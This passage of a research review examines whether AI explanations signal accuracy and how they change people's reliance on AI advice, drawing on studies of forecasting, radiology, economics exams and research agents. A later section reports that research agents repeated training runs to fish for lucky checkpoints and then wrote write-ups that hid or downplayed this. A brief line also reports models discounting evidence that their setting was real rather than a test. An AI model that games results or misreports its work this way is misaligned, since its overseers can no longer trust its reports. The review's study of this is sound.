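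The warning signs may lose their value first. The composite worked mainly by identifying weak explanations, and a capable model seldom writes one that appeals to gut feeling or contradicts its own number. Wen and colleagues found that preference training can also remove the obvious flaws from a model's arguments for wrong answers. An obvious flaw is still a reason to doubt a model's answer, but finding none may be very weak evidence that the answer is right.

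Features that a reader can check should be more reliable signs of accuracy. If a model says that three of the last twenty similar bills passed, the reader can look up the bills, see whether the model left any out and judge whether they were similar. A model can invent a precedent as easily as it can find one, so a precedent should count in the forecast's favour only if it passes these checks. How well the reasons fit the forecast is a less useful sign, because a model can write a fitting explanation for almost any number. A reader can test for this by giving the model a different forecast and asking it to justify that one. If the second explanation is just as convincing, neither explanation helps much in choosing between the forecasts.

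Researchers can test whether the features indicate accuracy for a particular model by using the same method as for people. They would collect the model's explanations for questions that closed after its training data ended, score each explanation for the features and compare those scores with the forecasts' Brier scores. The forecasts have to come from the same model under the same instructions. Otherwise, the features could look informative because a stronger model also writes better explanations, even if they didn't distinguish that model's good forecasts from its bad ones.

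## How explanations change the decisions of people who read them

Even an explanation that appears accurate in every way helps readers only if it leads them to accept more good advice or less bad advice. Researchers test this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong, with and without an explanation, and counting how often they accept the good and the bad advice.

### Trust and appropriate reliance

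Trust is the belief that an adviser will help when the outcome is uncertain, while reliance is behaviour, such as following the advice. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI advice. Interventions such as explanations had a positive effect in seven, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

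Greater reliance is easily mistaken for better judgement. In an invented example, an AI system answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and a reader either accepts each answer or gives the opposite one. The reader accepts 60 per cent of both the right and the wrong answers without explanations, and 80 per cent of both with them. The table shows how many questions the reader gets right.

| | AI right on 80 of 100 | AI right on 40 of 100 |
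|---|---|---|
| Reader accepts 60% of all answers | 56 | 48 |
| Reader accepts 80% of all answers | 68 | 44 |

With the stronger system, the reader accepts 64 right answers instead of 48 and rejects 4 wrong ones instead of 8, so correct decisions rise by 12. The explanations have not made the reader any better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The reader is still as likely to accept a wrong answer as a right one, so acceptance has a likelihood ratio of 1. The reader could have scored 80 by accepting every answer without reading it. With the weaker system, the same change in behaviour lowers the reader's score. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) therefore distinguishes between the loss from following advice too often or too rarely and the loss from failing to tell good advice from bad.

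*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) found results close to the first column. In the study, 240 people judged used-car prices with a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Explanations raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 per cent. People rejected 40.0 per cent of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be chance. They made more correct decisions with explanations, but in both conditions the odds that accepted advice was right were only about 1.2 times the odds for all advice.

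The system assessed each car from its photographs and again from its specifications, and some people saw both assessments. When the two agreed, people who saw them accepted right advice more often (80.0 per cent, against 70.8) but rejected wrong advice less often (25.0 per cent, against 37.5). When the two disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference. Yet the researchers had chosen the cars so that the advice was right equally often in both cases. Both assessments came from the same model, so people were treating one adviser as two, as in Goldman's example of the guru and the follower.

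### What people can tell from a model's explanation

A model may have some information about whether its answer is right that never reaches the reader. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches people. They gave each of 301 people 40 questions with a model's answers, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered academic multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. They also calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers, which the participants never saw.

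In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' ordinary explanations and estimated how likely the answers were to be right. The researchers found two gaps between these estimates and the models' confidence. One was that the models' confidence was much better calibrated. Estimates are well calibrated if, for example, answers rated 70 per cent likely to be right are right about 70 per cent of the time. On the multiple-choice questions, people were often very confident in the answers, although the models got only about half of them right.

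The other gap was in discrimination, measured as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores .50. The models' confidence scored between .75 and .78, while people's ratings scored about .59 or .60. The test was hard because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models' confidence was low, and most participants knew little about the academic subjects. The models are also old, and current ones would get more of the questions right.

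In the second experiment, the researchers varied the explanations shown to another 179 people. Each explanation began with a statement that the model was sure, somewhat sure or not sure, followed by long reasons, short reasons or none. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, much as raters of forecasts preferred longer ones. But their scores for telling right answers from wrong ones were .54 with long explanations and .57 with no reasons, so the extra text had not helped.

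People responded to the statements of certainty. The researchers then selected the cases in which the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" for an answer with a low probability. In these cases both gaps narrowed, though people's estimates were generally still less well calibrated than the models' confidence. This reanalysis of existing responses simulates a model whose wording matches its confidence, but it doesn't show how people would react to such a model over time.

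The remedy also depends on how well the model's confidence predicts its accuracy. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had a model rewrite explanations to sound unsure, starting with those for the answers in which the original model was least confident. In most of their tests, this worked no better than making every explanation sound unsure or leaving them all unchanged. The confidence measures often failed to identify which answers were wrong. The readers in these tests were language models.

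### Sources and visible contradictions

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of explanations and sources. In the study, 308 people each answered eight questions, such as whether lungs or skin contain a higher percentage of water, with help from a fictional AI called Theta that was right half the time. Theta's answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither. The last column of the table averages people's accuracy across the questions Theta got right and the ones it got wrong.

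| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | People's overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Kim and colleagues picked questions that most people get wrong, so when answers came without explanations or sources, people agreed with wrong ones more often than right ones. Explanations increased agreement with both. Sources alone increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as appropriate reliance requires. Adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers from 68.2 to 76.9 per cent, undoing most of that reduction.

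Participants clicked on a source in about a quarter of the cases where they could, and 189 of the 308 never clicked at all. Participants were right 60.1 per cent of the time when they clicked on a source and 49.2 per cent when they didn't, though the people who click may be more careful anyway. Some participants said that links made an answer more credible. The links in this experiment led to real, relevant pages, and invented ones might have made people's decisions worse.

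Some of Theta's explanations contradicted themselves. When asked whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, Theta answered yes, but its explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which would put only half of South Americans in Brazil. People still agreed with 69.7 per cent of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3 per cent when it didn't. Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and they may have differed from the rest in other ways.

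People are much more likely to read the evidence for an answer when it is placed beside the answer. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people an AI system's verdicts on factual claims, with two evidence documents that they could open on the same page. Participants had up to five minutes per claim to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research. All but three opened at least one document during the experiment. Participants used 73 per cent of the right verdicts and 36 per cent of the wrong ones, so the odds that a verdict was right were about twice as high among the verdicts they used as among all the verdicts.

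Written explanations made no significant difference to those decisions, but they made people less likely to open all the evidence. In the group without an explanation, 83 per cent opened all of it, compared with 55 and 57 per cent in the two groups with one. People who reported more trust in the system followed it more often and used the evidence less. The researchers had selected the evidence and told participants to treat it as reasonably reliable, so these results may not apply to links that a chatbot finds.

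### Highly rated explanations that did not help

Readers can rate an explanation highly without making better decisions because of it. *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations of a kind that had previously scored more than 4 out of 5 for qualities such as plausibility and coherence. A program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and a standard method calculated how much each input had affected the prediction. GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1 then turned those figures into prose. The same two models, rather than people, served as the readers. The table shows how often they gave the right answer.

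| Task | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the size of the forecast's error | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, in a second experiment | 45.0% | 47.9% |
| Predict how the forecast changes when an input does | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Estimate the error after studying five earlier weeks | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts based on distorted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

None of the first four differences was statistically significant. The experiments used only 60 weeks of forecasts, so they could have missed a moderate benefit.

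In the second experiment, some readers received a placebo, an explanation written for a different week that was just as fluent but irrelevant to the forecast in front of them. They were right 45.8 per cent of the time. Their confidence averaged 3.90 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.81 for readers without an explanation and 3.95 for those with the real one. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that confidence rose because text was present, whatever its content. The evidence for this is suggestive, since the increase from the irrelevant explanations narrowly missed statistical significance.

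For the last task, the researchers falsified the household's past electricity use, making it too low in cold seasons and too high in warm ones, and produced new forecasts and explanations from the false figures. The explanations described how the program had used these figures but gave no warning that they made no sense for the time of year. An explanation can accurately describe how a decision was made and still reassure a reader who ought to be worried. Explanations slightly increased the share of normal forecasts that readers correctly called reliable, from 95.0 to 98.3 per cent, so testing only normal forecasts would not have revealed the harm.

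Lukassen and colleagues think the gap between quality and usefulness could be larger for human readers, who may be more easily swayed by fluent prose. But people might also notice a strange meter reading that these models overlooked.

### A trial with radiologists

Professionals might make better use of an explanation because they know enough to find its mistakes. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to four groups. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from scans and a short description. One group had no AI help. The second saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, the third saw its five most likely diagnoses with a brief reason for each, and the fourth saw its diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

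Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors identify the model's errors. But when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, doctors followed 30.4 per cent of the diagnoses that came with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6 per cent of those that came with little or none. On these figures, the reasoning did not make doctors better at rejecting wrong advice.

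Part of the benefit came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75 per cent when it only gave a diagnosis. When the researchers compared only the cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant effect. They point out that this comparison leaves out cases where AI help mattered more. Another analysis, which adjusted for whether the advice was correct, still favoured step-by-step reasoning. The trial is good evidence that this format led to better diagnoses, but weaker evidence that doctors used the reasoning to catch mistakes.

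Doctors given a list of five possible diagnoses followed the first one 80 per cent of the time when both it and its explanation were wrong. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five seems complete, so doctors stop looking for other possibilities. Each format produced only four to seven wrong diagnoses, so the estimates of how often doctors followed wrong advice are rough. Doctors found all the formats about equally helpful, so asking them which they preferred would not have identified the best one.

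*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence in 11 of 57 studies. Three of those 11 still found problems such as over-reliance, particularly when explanations seemed very reassuring or time was short.

### When an explanation makes an answer cheap to check

AI advice is more likely to help when it makes the answer easier to check. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes this pattern in people who received two suggested answers from an AI. Suggestions helped when they narrowed a long text down to one specific possibility, or were close enough to correct that people could easily fix them. They failed when checking them took more effort than people had spent on their own first answer. The pattern comes from a review of the questions afterwards, not a controlled test, but it fits Boudreau and McCubbins's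 finding that reasons helped people with easy maths problems and not with difficult ones.

Explanations can also save time without improving accuracy. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers more efficiently, and no less accurately, when they had relevant passages from the source or a model's explanation. But with explanations, they relied more on answers that the AI had put together from several pieces of information. They may have accepted these answers because checking them was hard.

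Explanations help readers less when they can already check the answer themselves. Zhu and colleagues had 19 students who had passed a placement test judge a model's answers to competition maths problems. The students were right 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's working. With so few students, the difference may be due to chance. Among language models that judged the answers without doing any working of their own, accuracy rose from 55.0 to 84.8 per cent when they were also shown the working.

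Zhu and colleagues then looked for ways to rewrite explanations to help readers, again language models, spot errors. A simpler or more professional style had no consistent benefit. For maths, readers did better when the rewrite compared the explanation with several alternative answers and pointed out where they disagreed. For factual questions, readers did better when a stronger model checked each claim and marked the doubtful ones. Both methods added information from outside the original explanation. The gains were between 0.02 and 0.09 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

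### Procedures for readers

Recording one's own answer before seeing the AI's is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept advice. *VArify* (2026) lists others, such as delaying the AI's answer or prompting the reader to consider alternatives. Mishra and colleagues report that cognitive forcing reduces over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) but takes more effort. Zhu and colleagues add that it does not improve appropriate reliance. A reader who becomes more sceptical of everything will also reject more right advice. In the worked example with the stronger system, a reader who goes from accepting 80 per cent of answers to accepting 60 per cent rejects four more wrong answers and 16 more right ones.

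Answering before seeing the AI's advice can also make readers benefit less from good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved doctors' diagnoses if they came before the doctors had formed a view, but made little difference afterwards. Answering first therefore suits readers who are roughly as good at the task as the AI, or who would lose much more by accepting a wrong answer than by rejecting a right one. Because the explanation has not influenced these readers' answers, a matching answer from the AI is also better evidence that they are right than if they had seen the AI's answer first.

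Asking for the strongest contrary case has a similar drawback. In *Beyond Recommender* (2024), an AI that played devil's advocate reduced over-reliance but made people reject more correct advice, whether the AI's performance was high or low. An AI that analysed the case without directly recommending an answer reduced both kinds of error when its performance was low. A model can also argue persuasively against a correct answer, so a persuasive contrary case is poor evidence that the answer is wrong. The contrary case is more useful if it includes something the reader can check, such as a symptom that the first explanation left out.

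The evidence on easy verification suggests checking one decisive step, although none of these experiments tested that procedure directly. The reader picks a claim that could overturn the conclusion if it were false, and checks it against something other than the explanation. For the electricity forecasts, this could mean comparing last week's reading with the same week in earlier years. For the question about Brazil, it means looking up the two populations and dividing one by the other.

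Suppose that 95 per cent of right answers and 30 per cent of wrong ones pass such a check, and the reader accepts only those that pass. In the worked example, the reader would get 90 questions right with the stronger system and 80 with the weaker one. The reader would get 80 and 40 right by accepting every answer, and 20 and 60 right by rejecting every answer.

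## Checking whether the judge can act on its own explanation

Checking the decisive step of an explanation helps a reader assess that answer, but it doesn't show whether the judge can use the same knowledge elsewhere. An adviser may correctly define the sunk cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing with something because of what it has already cost, and still recommend another year of funding for a failing project because so much money has gone into it. To detect this, researchers have to score explanation and performance separately on the same topic.

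### Defining a concept and using it

An exam contains only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a subject, yet teachers usually conclude that a student who does well understands it. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference works because people misunderstand concepts in few and predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku's lines have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will expose the mistake.

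To make the argument precise, they treat a person's understanding of a concept as a rule that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that only someone with the correct rule would get entirely right. If f is the person's rule, f* is the correct rule and S is the keystone:

if f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

Correct exam answers are evidence that a person understands a concept only because people use a limited number of wrong rules. A language model might use a wrong rule that no person would, one that gives the right answer to every exam question but fails elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the Potemkin villages, façades that supposedly made empty places look like real settlements.

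In the paper's first example, GPT-4o clearly and correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme. When it had to write in that scheme, it chose words that didn't rhyme, though it recognised this when asked. A person who could explain the scheme and spot the error would be unlikely to make it.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. Each model first defined a concept, then had to recognise examples of it, produce an example that met certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't fit. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The table shows how they did on the other tasks when their definition was correct.

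| Task | Reported "potemkin rate" | Answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit an example | 0.40 | 40% |

The first rate is double the actual share of errors. A model could get half of those questions right by guessing, so doubling makes a rate of 1 equivalent to guessing.

These figures make a correct definition weak evidence that a model will produce a valid example. When a model failed to produce one, it had still given a correct definition at least 87 per cent of the time, so a correct definition can multiply the odds of a valid example by at most about 1.15.

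The researchers also had models write an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judge whether it was an example. On average, the judgement contradicted the first answer about 11 per cent of the time. The rate was 32 per cent for GPT-4o but no more than 2 per cent for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models trained to reason before answering. Yet DeepSeek-R1 got 52 per cent of the editing tasks wrong after defining the concept correctly, so a model's answers can be almost perfectly consistent and still be wrong.

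A further test used exam questions that a model had already answered correctly. The model wrote five related questions for each, answered them and then graded its own answers. To stop models from approving everything, the test also required them to write slightly incorrect answers on purpose and grade those. The models' grades differed from the expected ones about 31 per cent of the time. Mancoridis and colleagues call this a lower bound on misunderstanding, because a model can also approve an answer that is wrong. But if a model accidentally wrote a correct answer when asked for an incorrect one, and then rightly approved it, the procedure would count this as misunderstanding the concept. Some of the 31 per cent may therefore reflect difficulty in writing subtly wrong answers.

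### Would people have done better?

No group of people took the same test, so Mancoridis and colleagues have no human error rate to compare with the models' rates. They do give examples of failures that they think nobody who understood the concept would make.

People can also state a principle correctly without being able to use it. Many physics students can recite Newton's third law, that two objects exert equal forces on each other, and still answer that a heavy truck pushes harder on a small car than the car pushes on the truck. The physicist Eric Mazur found gaps like this among his own students at Harvard. So a correct definition isn't always enough to show understanding in people either. But students tend to make the same mistake, so a teacher who knows about it can write a question that catches it.

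Mancoridis and colleagues anticipate part of this objection, noting that we may not trust a student who states the quadratic formula until we see the student apply it a few times. They therefore tried a stricter keystone, in which a model had to define a concept and classify several examples correctly. This made only a modest difference to whether the model then answered all ten further questions correctly. But getting all ten right is a demanding standard, because a model that gets 90 per cent of such questions right would meet it only about 35 per cent of the time.

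Some of the answers are also open to dispute. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists labelled 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting. A model that disagrees with one of their labels may understand the bias but interpret the post differently. This is less of a problem in game theory, where a program could check the examples that models produced.

Exam results are still useful, since a model that gets 95 per cent of one set of exam questions right should do about as well on another set drawn from the same source. But the study gives less reason to infer from a good exam score that a model is competent at tasks the exam didn't include. The study's models date from 2024 and early 2025, so its error rates may not apply to current ones.

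### An irrelevant passage in an economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, tested 38 models, including more recent ones, on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, each with one correct answer and a worked solution. Akimitsu wrote a second version of every problem by adding a short passage, typically 37 words long, that looked relevant but did not change the answer. The models answered each version five times with the added instruction "Provide a complete explanation" and five times without it, which produced more than 45,000 scored answers.

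Another model, Grok 4.3, graded the answers and reasoning against the worked solutions, and a separate grader agreed with it on 97.6 per cent of a sample. The table shows the results when the models had to explain their answers.

| | Original problem | With the irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| The final answer is correct | 62.2% | 49.1% |
| The reasoning matches the worked solution | 57.9% | 45.9% |
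| The answer follows from the reasoning shown | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| The response contains an explanation | 93.2% | 92.4% |

The passage made the reasoning and the answers worse by similar amounts but hardly affected coherence, meaning whether the answer follows from the reasoning shown (third row). With the passage, at least 70 per cent of the wrong answers were coherent. Even if every correct answer was coherent too, finding that an answer is coherent would multiply the odds that it is correct by at most about 1.4.

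In the rhyme scheme case, GPT-4o gave the right explanation but didn't apply it, whereas these models mostly applied the wrong reasoning faithfully. An economist who could compare that reasoning with a worked solution would therefore learn a lot from it, and much more than a reader who could only tell whether the argument was coherent.

Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about six percentage points on average. Without the request, the models got 55.2 per cent of the original problems right and 43.6 per cent of the altered ones. Writing out the steps evidently helped them solve problems but didn't help them ignore the passage, since accuracy fell about as much on the altered problems with an explanation as without one. The cost per correct answer rose only from 2.8 to 3.1 cents.

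Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability gives no protection against the passage. Models that reason by default fell from 66.5 to 55.1 per cent correct, and models without a reasoning mode fell from 44.3 to 30.4 per cent. The losses are too close to tell apart in percentage points, but the first group lost about 17 per cent of its correct answers and the second about 31 per cent, so the models that reason may have been proportionally less vulnerable. They were also slightly more likely to change their answers between attempts when the passage was present, whereas models without a reasoning mode tended to repeat the same wrong answer, so getting the same answer twice is little reassurance that it is correct.

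The evidence for the title's claim that models became "more confident" is weaker. In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. They rated the altered problems 0.18 points easier on average, a difference that could be due to chance. The passage lowered scores more on problems that a model had rated easy, by 17.6 points in the easiest quarter and 6.1 in the hardest. But models had never solved 42 per cent of the problems in the hardest quarter, so their scores on those couldn't fall. When Akimitsu left out problems that a model had solved less than half the time, the relation with difficulty was no longer statistically clear.

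All the problems were in microeconomics. No people took the exam, so the study can't show that recent models are easier to mislead than people, and many graduate students would probably also assume that an examiner had included a passage for a reason. The study is still good evidence that a small change can lead these models to the wrong answer without making their explanations less coherent.

### Good actions with wrong explanations, and the reverse

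In both tests, the models mostly answered questions about described cases. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 practical tasks and scored its explanations and actions separately. The model looked at measurements, proposed a cause for the current problem, chose a change and then saw its effect.

One task was to make ten small programs run faster by adjusting the compiler, which turns a program into machine instructions. The other was to improve the training of a small image-recognition network by changing its hyperparameters, settings such as the size of the correction made after each error. An action succeeded if it improved the result, and an explanation succeeded if the measurements changed as it implied.

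| | Compiler tuning | Hyperparameter tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Successful actions | 72% | 60% |
| Successful explanations | 41% | 90% |

On one program, the model chose changes meant to reduce cache misses, which happen when a processor has to fetch data from slower memory. The program got up to 1.3 per cent faster, but the rate of cache misses stayed at about 22.2 per cent, so something else must have caused the improvement. In the network task, the model correctly worked out that switching training methods had made training unstable. It then tried to fix this by limiting the size of the corrections, and the network's error score rose from 0.77 to 1.17.

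Chacón Sartori suggests that the difference depends on how much the model can observe. Hardware counters give only indirect signs of what happens inside a processor, so the model falls back on standard advice, which often works for reasons the model can't observe. It can observe a network's error and instability directly, so it can diagnose the problem, but the right remedy depends on interactions among many settings.

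This is plausible, but two tasks can't establish it. They also differed in the number of available changes (12 for the compiler and 24 for the network), how much good advice the model had probably read, and how complicated the effects were. A better test would keep the task the same and hide some of the measurements, as Chacón Sartori proposes for future work.

The percentages are also less reliable than they look. The network task seems to have had only ten rounds, in which case 60 and 90 per cent are six and nine successes. An explanation could get credit because a measurement happened to move in the right direction, and Chacón Sartori puts the uncertainty at 10 to 15 percentage points. An appendix on how much past feedback the model should see reports that actions succeeded only 33 and 20 per cent of the time on average, which is hard to reconcile with the 72 per cent in the main results.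 Chacón Sartori also did not measure whether the explanations were coherent, but assumed they were because the required format linked each observation to a cause and an action.

The individual cases are still useful because they show what a user should do about each kind of failure. If a change makes a program faster and repeated timings confirm the gain, the user can keep the change and ignore the reason given for it. But they shouldn't use that reason to choose changes for another program. A user who receives a correct diagnosis should keep it and test the remedy separately.

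When Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 reasoned for longer about the compiler, their explanations conflicted with their results in 20 per cent of cases instead of 50, but the programs ran no faster. Chacón Sartori thinks the models may have become more cautious about trying changes they weren't sure of. A user who looked only at how well the explanations matched the results would have chosen the less useful setting.

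### Correct reasoning followed by a poor choice

A model can also work out what to do and then do something else. Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied this in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, using a game with 50 turns. On each turn, the player presses one of several buttons and gets a random reward. Each button has its own average reward, and the player tries to get the highest total.

In an example from the paper, green has given rewards of 0.3 and 0.24, blue 0.1, orange −0.5 and red 0.5, and the player has never pressed yellow. A greedy player presses red again because it has given the highest reward so far. With 45 presses left, trying yellow is usually better, since it uses only one press and yellow may turn out to be the best button. A standard method called upper confidence bound does this by adding a bonus to each button's average reward, with a larger bonus for buttons the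 player has tried less often.

The study tested three sizes of Gemma 2, a family of small models, and 87 per cent of their written rationales were correct. Even when the rationale was correct, the models made the greedy choice 64 per cent of the time. The greedy choice is right once a player has tried every button enough, but the models settled on one far too early. With ten buttons, the two larger models had tried only 65 per cent of them on average after 50 presses, and the smallest had tried 40 per cent.

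Writing out their reasoning first brought the models' choices closer to good play, but still left a large gap. When they wrote no reasoning before choosing, they tried only about 25 per cent of the buttons.

Schmied and colleagues then trained the models on the game, rewarding them for what their choices earned. The models explored more and the gap narrowed, although they still explored less than they should have. Unlike imitating text, which can teach a model how experts describe exploration, this training penalises the model when it presses the wrong button.

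An agent can also know a rule but misjudge whether it applies. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) found that models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real rather than part of a test.

### Research agents that describe more than they achieved

Button and rhyme tasks are useful for experiments because each attempt takes seconds to score. In open-ended work, an agent has to choose an idea, carry it out, interpret the results and report how it went. A reader who has only that report relies on the agent both to do the work and to provide the evidence of how well it was done.

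The research group Epoch AI tested this by giving AI agents a research problem that people had recently solved (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way of training a language model. The researchers compared the agents' methods with one in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither agent had seen.

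Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain on a generous assessment. But it made training much slower, and part of the gain didn't come from the method. After adjusting for both, the researchers credited it with 15 per cent, and even that gain seems to have come from existing techniques. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Neither write-up gave a fair picture of this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs so that a lucky one would make their method look better. Their working shows they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 said its repeats were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the trained model that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them. Both write-ups described the models' own methods in detail, although those methods did little, and barely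 acknowledged the earlier work the models had drawn on.

Owen and Bye note that the write-ups weren't directly untrue. A reader who checked each sentence might find nothing false and still get the wrong impression. Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. Either way, the record of the work showed much more than the finished account, so the researchers had to examine every result themselves.

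Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training. Both showed signs of remembering its details, but neither matched its result. Astra got the highest score with a partial version of the paper's method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several disappointing experiments. The comparison covers only one research problem, and even people who have read a paper often struggle to reproduce it. But it suggests that the agents had trouble carrying out ideas as well as having them.

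A larger collection of AI-written research has similar problems. According to EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* (2026), researchers at Carnegie Mellon and US national laboratories assessed 135 papers from nine AI agents. They found integrity defects in 114, and none of the 135 met all the criteria that scientists had set. The findings also suggest that checking only the final manuscript has limits.

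Good engineering doesn't guarantee good research either. In the example from Kapoor and colleagues, the agents completed all of the engineering without human help, but the expert reviewers rejected their papers. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that tests with easily verified answers are too narrow to show whether agents can automate research. An agent that writes working code and a convincing paper has shown two of the skills research needs, but it may still have chosen a poor experiment or drawn the wrong conclusion from a good one.

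### People who know what to do and don't do it

People can also explain a task well without being able to do it, and institutions often allow for this. Many countries require learner drivers to pass a road test as well as a theory test, and hospitals don't let trainee surgeons operate alone just because they passed a written exam. A client who accepts an AI system's explanation as proof of competence is holding it to a lower standard than these institutions apply to people.

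Goldberg's clinical psychologists had a related problem. Formulas that copied how they weighted the evidence were usually more accurate than they were. But the psychologists hadn't stated those weights, so this isn't quite a failure to follow their own explanations.

Replacing the judge with a formula can also work for a language model, if its explanation is a precise rule. A model that describes the upper confidence bound correctly can probably write a short program that calculates it and presses the right button every time. The user can test that program, and no longer has to rely on the model to follow its own advice. This is much harder for a rule such as "choose the most promising experiment", because nobody knows how to program it.

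Knowing that a judgement is unreliable doesn't always help people either, as Kahneman's army assessors show. People also fail to act on what they know because they are tired, afraid or tempted, or because an old habit is hard to break. These causes probably don't explain why a model mishandles a rhyme scheme it has just described, so advice that helps people act on what they know, such as removing temptations, may not help a model.

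Chacón Sartori also compares the model with doctors, who can often diagnose diseases they can't treat. A good doctor recognises this and refers the patient to someone else, while the model prescribed a remedy whether or not it was likely to work. The comparison is a little unfair, because the experiment required the model to choose a change in every round. A fairer test would let the model decline or ask for help, then check whether it did so in the cases it would have got wrong. For a client, knowing when to decline may matter more than closing the gap between explaining and acting, since an adviser who admits they can explain a problem but shouldn't be the one to fix it has prevented most of the harm.

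### Which gaps have narrowed

The clearest improvement is on short tasks where a program can check the result. Leading models now prove important new theorems, which they couldn't do if they could explain proof techniques but not use them. In a formal proof, the explanation and the performance are the same text, so there can be little gap between them. The experiments with buttons suggest that outcome training can also narrow the gap where the two are separate.

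Models trained to reason also seem less likely to contradict themselves. In early 2025, o3-mini already contradicted itself only 1.5 per cent of the time when recognising its own examples, compared with 32 per cent for GPT-4o. That task is easy, though. When o3-mini had to write new questions, answer them and grade the answers, it did no better than average, and its grades differed from the expected ones about 33 per cent of the time.

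The economics exam took place in 2026, but its 38 models included some older ones, such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4, and its averages combine strong and weak models. A client therefore can't conclude from the average loss of 12 points that a particular current model would lose as much. Qwen3.7 Max, the most accurate model overall, was among those least affected by the irrelevant passage. But 37 of the 38 models did worse with the passage, so it would be risky to assume that a current model would be unaffected.

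Models have also improved at work that cannot be checked automatically, but a large gap remains. Owen and Bye report exceptionally fast progress, with recent models scoring far better than models from a year earlier would have. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that lead its index of AI capabilities. A high score on the index was therefore not enough to show that a model could do the job.

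Measuring the remaining gap is also getting harder. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for the evaluation group METR that abilities relevant to AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. A published result may describe a weakness that the next model no longer has, or miss one that only appears on longer tasks. For a client, a small trial with the current model on the actual job is better evidence than an old failure rate or a good explanation of how to do the job.

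## Building a test that scores decisions and explanations separately

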